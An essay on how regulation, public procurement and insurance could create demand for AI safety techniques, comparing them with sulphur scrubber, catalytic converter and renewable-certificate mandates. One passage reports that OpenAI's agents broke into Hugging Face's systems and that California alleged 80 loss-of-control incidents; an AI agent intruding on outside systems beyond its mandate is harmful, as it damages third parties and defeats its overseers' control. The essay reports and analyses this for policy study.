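# Regulation and public procurement as sources of demand for AI safety techniques

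## What does demand-pull mean for AI safety techniques?

Demand-pull policies raise the expected sales or use of a technology so that others develop and adopt it. A standard example is a law requiring electricity suppliers to get a share of their power from renewable sources, which creates customers for cheaper wind turbines without the government funding research. Technology-push policies lower the cost of developing a technology, mainly by funding research.

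In *Promoting Clean Energy Innovation*, Popp (2019) ties each kind of policy to a different market failure. Firms don't pay for the pollution they cause, so they have little reason to buy equipment that reduces it, and demand-pull policy enlarges the small market for that equipment. Others can use new knowledge without paying for it, so inventors do less research than is best for society, and push policy makes up some of the shortfall.

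Both failures have a likely counterpart in AI. A safety technique is a method, tool or service that lowers the chance or the harm of an AI system's dangerous behaviour, misuse or theft. Much of that harm would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. And a developer that shares a safety breakthrough bears the cost while its rivals use the result for free, as the law professor Yonathan Arbel argues in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may therefore face an adoption gap, which is the amount by which a technique's cost exceeds what the developer would get back from it without any policy. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and saves the developer $4 million, the gap is $6 million, and a demand-pull policy has to cover it with extra sales, a credible penalty or some other saving.

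### Does demand drive invention?

Economists have argued about demand-pull for more than sixty years. Schmookler (1962), in *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity*, held that new goods and techniques are unlikely to appear unless there is already some demand for them, even if it is latent. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, sets out Schmookler's two premises. The first is that many people can invent, and they turn to whatever pays. The second is that a bigger market pays more and exposes more inventive people to its problems.

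Schmookler's main evidence was a comparison of industries' investment in equipment with the number of patents on equipment for their use, covering up to 23 industries over periods between 1936 and 1950. Investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, which suggested that inventions went to the industries that were spending, whichever industry produced them. When he instead sorted patents by the industry that produced them, that industry's sales accounted for only about 43 percent of the variation. He attributed the difference to knowledge, because chemical and electronics firms could draw on richer science and so invented more per dollar of sales.

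Later studies of individual firms went further and concluded that demand was the dominant influence on innovation. *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) reviewed several of these studies and found their conclusions seriously flawed and often invalid. Many of the studies defined "demand" so loosely that it could include almost any influence on an inventor, and they did not all address the same question. Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that some of the studies left out basic research and looked at how inventions spread instead of how they arose. They accepted that demand was necessary for innovation but worried that governments would think it was sufficient and cut research budgets.

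Scherer then reran Schmookler's test on a much wider sample, 443 large US corporations and the 15,112 patents they received between June 1976 and March 1977, and found a weaker form of the same result. Investment by the using industry accounted for 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents, while purchases of materials accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in materials patents. An industry that invested 10 percent more drew only about 7 percent more equipment patents, so returns diminished. Among the industries doing the inventing, sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation in patents. When Scherer also sorted these industries into seven groups by the richness of their science, he could explain 81 percent. He concluded that any adequate account needs both demand and technological opportunity.

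However, Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, followed 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found support for technology-push but none for demand as a driver of growth or innovation. Henderson and Newell (2011), in *Introduction and Summary*, drew on histories of agriculture, chemicals, computing, the internet and the life sciences, and identified well-managed public research, fast-growing demand and open competition as the common factors. They chose industries that had succeeded, so the histories don't show how often the same combination failed. Popp reports a more direct test, a study of solar patents in 13 European countries between 1978 and 2008, which found that public research funding led to more private patenting where a feed-in tariff (a guaranteed price for solar power) accompanied it.

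Demand that exists only because a government created it can fail to encourage major inventions. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that filings of the most important wind-power patents fell steeply just as policy was creating a market worth billions of dollars. The industry had quickly settled on one design, which left little room for a radically different one. Inventors also doubted that the policies would last long enough for them to earn a return on years of work, and research funding was falling.

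Demand-pull and research funding are both needed, but the balance depends on how mature the technology is. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, match policies to stages of maturity: no demand-pull for a concept, then government purchases of demonstration units, then guaranteed prices and mandates as the technology reaches the market. Some of the criticism of the demand studies therefore matters less for AI safety than it did for industrial policy. Mowery and Rosenberg complained that the studies measured the spread of technologies, and Hötte concedes that patents are a poor record of diffusion and use. But spread is what matters for a safety technique that already works. The critics' case for research funding still holds for techniques that do not work yet.

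### Five safety techniques

Five examples cover most of the ground:

- A misuse classifier is an AI model that screens users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks an exchange that looks like, say, help with a nerve agent.
- Protection of model weights guards the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
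- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm if someone asked it to, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack.
- In an interpretability-based audit, an examiner studies the computations inside a model, as well as its answers, for signs of behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.
- Marking of AI-generated content embeds a signal in a picture, recording or text, or attaches a record of its origin, so that software can later recognise it.

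The list overlaps with what *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for a British think tank, calls AI assurance technologies, which also include alignment methods (ways of making a model pursue its developer's goals) and general tools for managing risk. The briefing cites a forecast that this market would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. It also names weak current demand as one of three obstacles for companies entering the field, so the forecast seems to assume the growth in demand that needs explaining.

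The five techniques are probably not equally ready for demand-pull. Access controls on model weights are based on decades of ordinary computer security. Examining a model's internal computations for hidden behaviour is much closer to research, and a law requiring it too early could lock in a poor method.

Who builds the technique also matters. Misuse classifiers and protections for model weights have to fit into a developer's own systems, so its staff do much of the work even when they buy components. Outsiders can more easily supply evaluations and audits. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways mention Gryphon Scientific, a company that tested for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with OpenAI and Anthropic before Deloitte bought it. An outside supplier needs paying customers to stay in business, while an internal team has to compete with product teams for staff and computing time.

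In Scherer's patent data, three quarters of the equipment inventions traced to particular manufacturing industries were processes that the inventing industry used itself. But demand was somewhat more closely linked to inventions that firms sold to other industries, accounting for 58 percent of the variation, against 44 percent for those used within the inventing industry. Nobody has shown that software follows a similar pattern, but if it does, policy could encourage invention by outside suppliers at least as effectively as by internal teams.

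### Required, bought and used well

The car seat belt shows that a safety device can be on sale, and then legally required, long before people generally use it. Arbel recounts that Ford offered belts in 1956 for an extra $9 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959. US federal law required seat belts in new passenger cars from 1968, but wearing a three-point belt took decades to become a general habit.

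Developers can similarly adopt AI safety techniques with little effect on safety. A developer can install a misuse classifier and set it so loosely that it blocks almost nothing. It can pay for a dangerous-capability evaluation, receive the results after the model's release and change nothing. A mark on a generated image meets a legal duty even if cropping removes the mark. All of these would appear as adoption in sales figures.

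Buyers may not notice differences in AI safeguards, most of which are at least as hard for a customer to inspect as home insulation. Popp reports that high energy prices did little to encourage innovation in insulation, which builders install and residents rarely see or change, but that changes in building codes did encourage it.

### Four sources of demand

Law is the most familiar source of demand. It can require developers to use a technique or reach a result, and the developers pay the cost of complying. Regulators or courts enforce it, usually with fines or orders.

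In government purchasing, an agency makes a safeguard a condition of winning a contract or gives bidders credit for it. Taxpayers pay for the safeguard through the contract price, unless the supplier absorbs the cost. The agency enforces the term by refusing to award the contract, withholding payment or ending the contract.

An insurer can charge a careful developer less or decline to cover a careless one. The developer pays for both the premium and the safeguards. The insurer enforces the safeguards through what it refuses to cover and through the standards and audits described in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

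Public testing bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, evaluate models with public funds, though developers contribute access and staff time. Where testing is voluntary, nobody enforces the findings, and any demand-pull comes from developers wanting to show a good result or avoid a bad one.

These sources can combine. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, the government creates demand for private regulators' services by setting targets for outcomes. AI companies buy these services from competing regulators to show that they meet the targets. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explores the proposal with a game-theory model.

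### Three ways to write a requirement

Whoever creates the demand has to say what counts as meeting it. A design standard does this by requiring a particular method, such as a rule that developers must keep model weights on machines with no internet connection. Compliance is easy to check, but the standard goes out of date as soon as someone finds a better method.

A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method open. An AI version might require that a developer's safeguards stop 99 percent of the requests in a secret set of questions about biological weapons. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (2012) lists measuring the result among the main difficulties with such rules. It also cites the White House budget office's warning that a standard with only one feasible way to meet it is not a true performance standard. When firms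 are free to choose the method, they choose whatever is closest to market. Popp notes that broad renewable-energy mandates mostly encouraged innovation in wind, the cheapest option at the time, while solar needed a guaranteed price.

A process requirement calls for a plan, a report or an audit without specifying a method or a result. One example would be a rule that every frontier developer must publish a plan for evaluating dangerous capabilities and report on how it followed the plan. Regulation scholars call this approach *management-based regulation*. It suits a field in which officials know less than the companies they oversee, but it creates only weak demand for any particular technique. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways draw a comparison with climate policy, arguing that governments would not have driven nearly enough innovation in clean technology if they had only required companies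 to report emissions.

Real rules often mix the three. The Mercatus Center treats design and performance standards as two ends of a spectrum. Its example of the purest performance standard is "Be safe", an instruction once common at the US aviation regulator. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, in Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's summary, tells providers of the riskiest advanced models to evaluate them and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The duty to evaluate is largely a process requirement. The duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity is close to "Be safe", and how much protection for model weights it leads providers to adopt depends on who decides what is adequate.

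### Research without users

Technology-push alone does not ensure that anyone uses the technology it produces. Nelson (1959) wrote that inventing a useful device is one thing and that its production and use "are something else again". Popp similarly says that clean energy research subsidies add to the supply of technology but do not create demand for it. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, has no built-in customer for what it funds, and public funders of AI safety research are mostly in the same position.

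Weak demand is not the obstacle where no safety technique works, and Arbel thinks AI does not yet have its equivalent of the three-point seat belt. But a public grant could well pay a university group to develop an audit that catches hidden behaviour in a model, and the group could publish the method for every frontier developer to read. A developer that is competing for market share and has to pay for the audit up front can still decide not to run it.

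## Why might a frontier developer not adopt a safety technique that works?

A hypothetical frontier developer has a turnover of $50 billion a year. An audit that catches hidden behaviour in its models would cost $100 million a year and return $40 million, mostly by finding faults that would otherwise drive customers away. The adoption gap is $60 million. The developer could easily afford that, since it is only 0.12 percent of turnover, but it would still turn the audit down if it considered only profit.

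Laws, government contracts and insurance can each add something to the $40 million. The developer adopts the technique when:

private benefit + expected penalty avoided + contract profit protected + premium saved ≥ cost

The expected penalty avoided is the size of the penalty multiplied by how much the technique lowers the chance of paying it. An audit that cuts the chance of a $600 million fine by ten percentage points is worth $60 million, which just closes the gap. A contract's value to the developer is its profit, so protecting a $300 million contract with a 20 percent margin would also close the gap. Smaller benefits can be added together as long as they don't overlap. For example, avoiding a penalty saves the developer little if an insurer would reimburse it.

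A developer may gain little from a safety technique that works, and the technique may cost more than it appears to. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the distortions that lead companies to take too little care and checks for them in frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in finding problems that insurers could fix, though he says the company did not fund the research.

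### Harm that falls on outsiders

Competition does reward some safety work. Trout's example is hallucination, in which chatbots present invented claims as fact. This harms customers directly, so a developer that fixed it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Developers have much less commercial incentive to stop a terrorist from using a model to plan an attack, because they don't bear the victims' losses. If the invented developer's audit also saved strangers $500 million a year, the developer's private benefit would still be $40 million.

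Lawsuits could make the developer pay for some of that harm, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Trout considers a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Based on 2025 finances, he judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it and that several startups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay only if their investors were willing to put in more money.

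Trout earlier treated this as the industry's main problem, but he now thinks other distortions matter at least as much. One reason is that he doubts Sam Altman at OpenAI or Elon Musk at xAI would act much differently if their companies had to set aside $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is only an intuition, and it doesn't cover harm for which nobody can sue successfully. Trout notes that when many AI agents interact, victims would struggle to show which developer caused the damage.

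Some of the harm from a developer's accident would fall on its rivals. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the American public and regulators turned against the whole industry, not only the plant's owner. Trout thinks a comparable AI accident could turn them against the whole AI industry, which tempts each developer to save money on safety and rely on its competitors to protect the industry's reputation.

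### Copying and delay

Rivals can also copy what a developer learns. Trout builds on Arbel's argument about shared breakthroughs, adding that ideas and algorithms leak more easily than physical assets and that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs. He contrasts this research with refining established methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which developers already do extensively.

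Developers' ability to copy each other helps explain why they invent too few safety techniques, but it is a weaker explanation for why they leave a working one unused. Once a rival has published an audit method, for example, another developer gets it for free and pays only to adapt it to its own models. Copying may still encourage developers to wait, because the first to adopt a technique makes the mistakes that everyone else learns from.

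Delay is probably the larger cost. The invented developer earns about $960 million a week. If the audit held up a release that brings in a tenth of sales, one week's delay would postpone about $96 million of revenue, nearly as much as the audit costs in a year. Much of that money would arrive later, unless customers went to a rival. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, which Trout puts at about 75 times its last annual revenue, and startups that fail to grow as promised can lose their backing. Their managers therefore see falling behind as a more pressing danger than a rare and uncertain catastrophe.

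Trout offers suggestive evidence that the race affects safety work. He cites press reports that leading developers rushed dangerous-capability evaluations or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. None of this evidence separates the effect of the race from the effects of the other distortions.

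### Loss of usefulness

A safeguard can make the product worse. A misuse classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents will sometimes block a toxicologist, and strict controls on model weights slow down the developer's own researchers. If false alarms reduced the invented developer's sales by 0.1%, it would lose $50 million a year, and that loss would not appear in the safety team's budget.

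Some safety techniques burden a developer much more than others. A dangerous-capability evaluation takes time and computing power but doesn't change the product unless the developer acts on a bad result.

### Overconfidence

Managers may also underestimate the danger. Trout points to research that finds technology founders unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and to venture capital, which rewards long shots. Catastrophes are too rare for managers to learn much about the risk from experience, the way they soon do with frequent errors. The race also favours overconfidence, because the developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

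Even developers with good intentions can release a dangerous system by mistake. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging such a system safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 40 percent. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Overconfidence also weakens policy, because a developer uses its own estimates when deciding whether to adopt a technique. If an audit lowers the chance of a $600 million fine by ten percentage points but managers believe it lowers it by only two, they will value the audit at $12 million instead of $60 million. This is one of Trout's arguments for making catastrophe insurance compulsory, since an insurer would set the premium using its own estimate of the risk.

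### When customers bear the harm

A developer's business customers often do suffer when its model misbehaves, and they would pay to avoid it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to ask how much safety this produces. The model has one AI provider and several client firms that compete with one another. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the provider's AI in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation and the provider does not. Events happen in this order:

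1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over a fee.
3. Each client chooses how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The clients compete by choosing how much to sell.

A client's cost per sale is a + b/s^β, where s is the amount of useful safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, b is the extra cost that safety training can reduce, and β sets how quickly that extra cost falls as s grows. The client adds its own data, k, to the provider's data, n. The provider's data suits the client's business less well than the client's own data does, so s = k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

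At the third stage each client has a target for s and buys whatever the provider has not supplied. Competition raises the target because a client with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. If there are five clients whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a client's profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's total profit is. If β is 1, the client then aims for about 50 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

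The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for its safety training alone and recovers the money only through fees, which give it a share of each client's gain. Suppose extra training costs the provider $10 million and is worth $2 million to each of ten clients. The training is worth doing, since the clients gain $20 million in total. But if the provider's bargaining power gets it 40 percent of each gain, it collects $8 million and loses $2 million. The clients would be better off if together they paid enough to cover the training, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has spent the money.

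With equal bargaining power, ρ at one half and a flat subscription fee, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry if the clients are also adding data. Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because competition also makes clients willing to pay more for a safer AI. This can cancel the shortfall when the provider does all the safety training and the clients compete hard.

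As long as clients make up for a provider's underinvestment in safety, extra spending by the provider replaces theirs and leaves the final product no safer. Underinvestment is therefore less worrying for toxic or unqualified answers, which clients can train the model to avoid. But a client such as a travel agency can't guard the provider's model weights or examine the model's internal computations. Clients probably can't make up for underinvestment in those techniques, so it reduces safety directly.

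Tsoy's results cover minor errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. The model assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, so it can't show how a loss of capability would affect adoption. Its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. In an appendix with several competing providers, safety spending stays the same and only fees fall. This result is hard to reconcile with Trout's account of the race, probably because Tsoy's model has no release deadlines. In another appendix, moving existing liability from clients to the provider doesn't change safety spending either, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

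### When a weak rule lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never reduces safety, whether it applies to the provider or to its clients. A very strict minimum could make the AI unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different result. In the simplest version of their model, a general-purpose developer and a specialist who adapts its system first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. Revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level, while each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

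In the paper's worked example, all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to make up the difference or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter.

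The two models differ over how clients respond when the developer cuts back on safety. Tsoy's clients aim for a fixed total level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves, so a required minimum below that level changes nothing. In the other model, the client is a specialist that normally adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts back loses revenue. A weak rule protects the developer from that loss by forcing the specialist to do more. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its assumption against real contracts.

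Laufer and colleagues find that regulating both parties avoids the problem. In the same example, minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist double the final safety level and raise both payoffs to 0.25. A simple promise could not have achieved this, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

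### What developers adopt without a legal duty

Developers promise safeguards that no law requires, and sometimes deliver them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent (Apple) to 83 percent (OpenAI). The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

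A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. High scores are hard to interpret too, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Still, the weakest results were for a safeguard that customers can't see, and the adoption gap is likely to be wide for safeguards of that kind.

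Promises to stop work are especially hard to keep. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with such a lead loses less by stopping, so the new condition limits pauses to cases where delay would hurt the company less.

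In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work on its next model wherever that work did not meet tighter controls. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both companies accepted delays while competing with other developers, apparently without any regulator ordering them to.

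In September both companies also promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

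OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken of giving assessors "employee-like access", but researchers interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

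It is debatable whether this counts as unprompted adoption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as something nobody forced OpenAI to do, although he too thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as under pressure. California had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent assessments. The lawsuit alone probably raised the penalties OpenAI expected, before any court had ruled.

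Some of the work also benefits the developer itself. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help find and fix faults, and ITPro reports that this analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A developer might well pay for that even without an incident to prompt it.

### Does demand last after an incident?

An incident makes safety work more valuable to a developer while customers, investors and prosecutors are paying attention. Suppose an audit costs a developer $100 million in the first year, and an incident raises the audit's private benefit from $40 million to $110 million for that year. The developer adopts the audit. When the benefit falls back to $40 million, the developer will drop the audit if it still costs $100 million a year, but will keep it if $90 million of the first year's cost was for setup and running it costs only $10 million a year.

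By this reasoning, pauses should end soonest, because each extra week of pausing adds a week of delay, while security systems should last longer once a developer has built them. Too little time has passed since July 2026 to test this. OpenAI's pledge on evaluators narrowed within about two months, but the agreements it signed in November were only a first phase.

Nuclear power has a much longer record. After Three Mile Island, US plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice, and Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation even now. Besides the memory of the accident, operators have had insurance and regulation to keep them involved. They must be members to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, their inspection results affect their premiums, and the federal regulator can revoke their licences.

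## What did energy and emissions mandates do for the technologies they required?

Unlike a nuclear operator, which protects its own plant by preventing accidents, the owner of a coal-fired power station gains almost nothing from removing sulphur dioxide from its smoke, because the harm falls on people downwind. Government rules have therefore created nearly all the demand for equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, and for equipment that cleans car exhaust. Renewable electricity is slightly different, because customers will buy it without a law if the price is low enough. The United States has had mandates for all three technologies long enough to show what happened to cost, performance and invention.

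### Sulphur dioxide scrubbers

Sulphur dioxide irritates the eyes, nose and throat and is a main cause of acid rain. Scrubbers remove it from coal smoke by passing the smoke through a chemical, usually wet limestone, that absorbs the gas. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces the history of scrubbers through patents, public research budgets, conference papers, plant records and interviews.

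Scrubbers were already an old technology when Congress took an interest in them. London power stations used them as early as 1926, and the US government funded research on them from 1955. But in 1971 American power plants operated only three commercial scrubbers. Utilities relied instead on low-sulphur coal, tall chimneys that spread the sulphur dioxide over a wider area, or changing how they ran their plants to suit the weather.

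Congress passed three air pollution laws between 1955 and 1967, but they gave the federal government little power to enforce anything. Three later rules mattered much more:

| Rule | Requirement | Ways to comply | Effect on scrubbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 standard | New plants may emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat | Low-sulphur coal, cleaned coal or a scrubber | A national market, weakened by lawsuits |
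| 1979 standard | New plants must remove 70 to 90 percent of the gas, depending on the coal | In practice, a scrubber | A guaranteed market at new plants, but utilities built fewer than expected |
| 1990 trading programme | Total emissions must stay under a national cap, with tradable permits | Any method, or buying permits | Fewer sales than expected, because many plants changed their coal |

The 1979 rule was formally a performance standard, but only a scrubber could meet it, so it was close to a design standard.

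Utilities challenged the 1971 limit in court. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that methods of meeting the limit already worked well enough, and the utilities argued that scrubbers didn't. The agency responded by funding more demonstrations, including three prototypes in 1972 at a power plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. Its spending on sulphur dioxide research peaked in 1975.

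Despite the lawsuits, the number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004) found that scrubbers spread in each country once national rules became strict enough to require or encourage them. By then, about 30 percent of US coal-fired capacity had them.

Early scrubbers were unreliable. Deposits could block one after a few days, and crews cleared the blockages with shovels, jackhammers and even dynamite. Utilities first put boiler staff in charge of scrubbing, which is a chemical process, and later hired chemical engineers or trained specialists. Taylor and colleagues studied records from 88 plants and found that operating costs fell by 17 percent each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. The price of a standard new scrubber halved over about twenty years, and by 1989 the best wet scrubbers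 removed 95 percent of sulfur dioxide. Much of this progress depended on running full-size plants for years, which a research grant alone could not have paid for.

### Rules or research money?

Taylor and colleagues also compared the effects of regulation and research funding on patents. Inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year before 1970, despite 15 years of public research funding, and at least 76 a year after 1970. The timing of new laws, plus one law that the industry expected but Congress never passed, explained 64 percent of the variation in a carefully selected set of 1,237 patents. In a broader set of 2,681 patents, the timing of laws explained 39 percent and public research spending 4 percent.

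The 64 percent figure probably overstates regulation's influence, because it depends on a judgment about when each law began and stopped affecting inventors. The jump in 1970 doesn't depend on that judgment. Patent counts are also a poor measure of what the research money achieved. The prototypes the EPA paid for were important to the design most of the world now uses, and the agency built them partly to defend its own rule in court.

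Public money also helped people share what they knew. The EPA funded a regular conference for utilities, scrubber companies and university researchers. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed considered it essential. Before the late 1970s, only 20 percent of the co-author links in the conference's papers were between people from different kinds of organisation. That share rose substantially after the 1979 standard, perhaps because utilities had stopped arguing about whether they would have to use scrubbers and needed them to work.

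The rules had two unintended effects on demand. The 1979 standard applied only to new and heavily modified plants, so utilities kept old ones running longer. Some also modified old plants and risked the EPA enforcing the standard against them. An AI law that exempted existing models would create a smaller problem, since frontier developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace plants.

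Some inventors also guessed wrong about future rules. During the 1980s they expected Congress to require moderately effective, cheap equipment at old plants, so they worked on dry scrubbers, which use less water and cost less than wet ones. Patents peaked in 1988 in anticipation of a bill that failed. The 1990 trading programme then let a utility burn low-sulphur coal at most of its plants and install wet scrubbers at a few, and the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared. The expectation of a law can be enough to start research, but inventors who lose money by guessing wrong may be slower to respond to the next proposal.

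### Catalytic converters

In 1970, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, and concluded that regulation had to shape the market (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*). He saw himself as speaking for the industry, and the problem he described was an adoption gap.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from 1975-model cars to be at least 90 percent below 1970 levels, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). Carmakers had no production technology that could meet this limit. The Act has become a standard example of a technology-forcing rule, meaning a performance standard that no available technology meets when lawmakers adopt it. Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research group, uses the Act to explain the idea, and Gerard and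 Lave (2005) examine it in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*.

Carmakers said the limit was impossible to meet. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, part of a collection of industry warnings about regulation, includes testimony from the manufacturers' association that carmakers would have to shut down. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, called the bill a threat to the entire American economy. The collection is weighted towards warnings that turned out to be wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are right.

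Congress allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them (Vinsel, *Establishing the State of the Art*). American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester applied for suspensions. Between 1972 and 1975 the agency assessed the technology itself and held a series of hearings, so it did not have to rely entirely on what the carmakers told it. The deadlines were postponed more than once.

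The catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns harmful gases into less harmful ones, was the technology that succeeded. A later version, the three-way converter, also cuts nitrogen oxide emissions. It could meet the toughest of the original limits without the loss of fuel economy and performance that most other methods caused. Carmakers had invested heavily in converters, but catalyst manufacturers led the development of the core technology.

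Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that cars are now 99 percent cleaner than in 1970. Later standards and better engines contributed to this improvement, along with the 1970 Act. The article gives much of the credit for the converter to California, which has authority to set stricter limits than the federal government and used it early. The state's limits gave suppliers a large market that did not depend entirely on the national deadline.

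Companies could not legally sell cars that failed the standard, which is a much heavier penalty than most fines, but after the postponements carmakers may have doubted that the government would enforce it. If a carmaker would lose $2 billion from a halt in sales, and its managers think there is a 2 percent chance of one, the expected penalty is $40 million. A certain fine of $100 million would give the company two and a half times as much reason to comply.

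The threat was also weaker if every carmaker failed together, because the government would then have had to close the country's car factories or back down. Once one company could comply, the government could enforce the rule against the others and buyers would still have cars to choose from. Carmakers therefore shared an interest in none of them succeeding too early, while catalyst manufacturers had an incentive to show that the limits were achievable. The one-year suspension probably helped because it let the agency delay the deadline without abandoning the standard, although it also rewarded companies for arguing that they weren't ready.

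### How renewable certificates work

A renewable portfolio standard uses a milder penalty, fixed in advance. In the US, 27 states and Washington DC have such standards (Barbose 2026, *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards*). Suppliers usually show compliance with tradable certificates. A regional body issues one numbered certificate for each megawatt-hour of electricity from a registered renewable generator (Greenstone and Nath 2021, *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?*). In most states the generator can sell the certificate separately from the electricity.

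Suppose a supplier sells 1 million megawatt-hours in a year and the state requires a 20 percent renewable share, so the supplier needs 200,000 certificates. Its own wind farm earns 150,000, and it has to buy the other 50,000, which cost $1.25 million at $25 each. Most states also let a supplier make a fixed payment for each missing certificate. If the payment is $50, the supplier will spend at most $2.5 million on the shortfall, because it can pay the state instead of buying certificates at a higher price.

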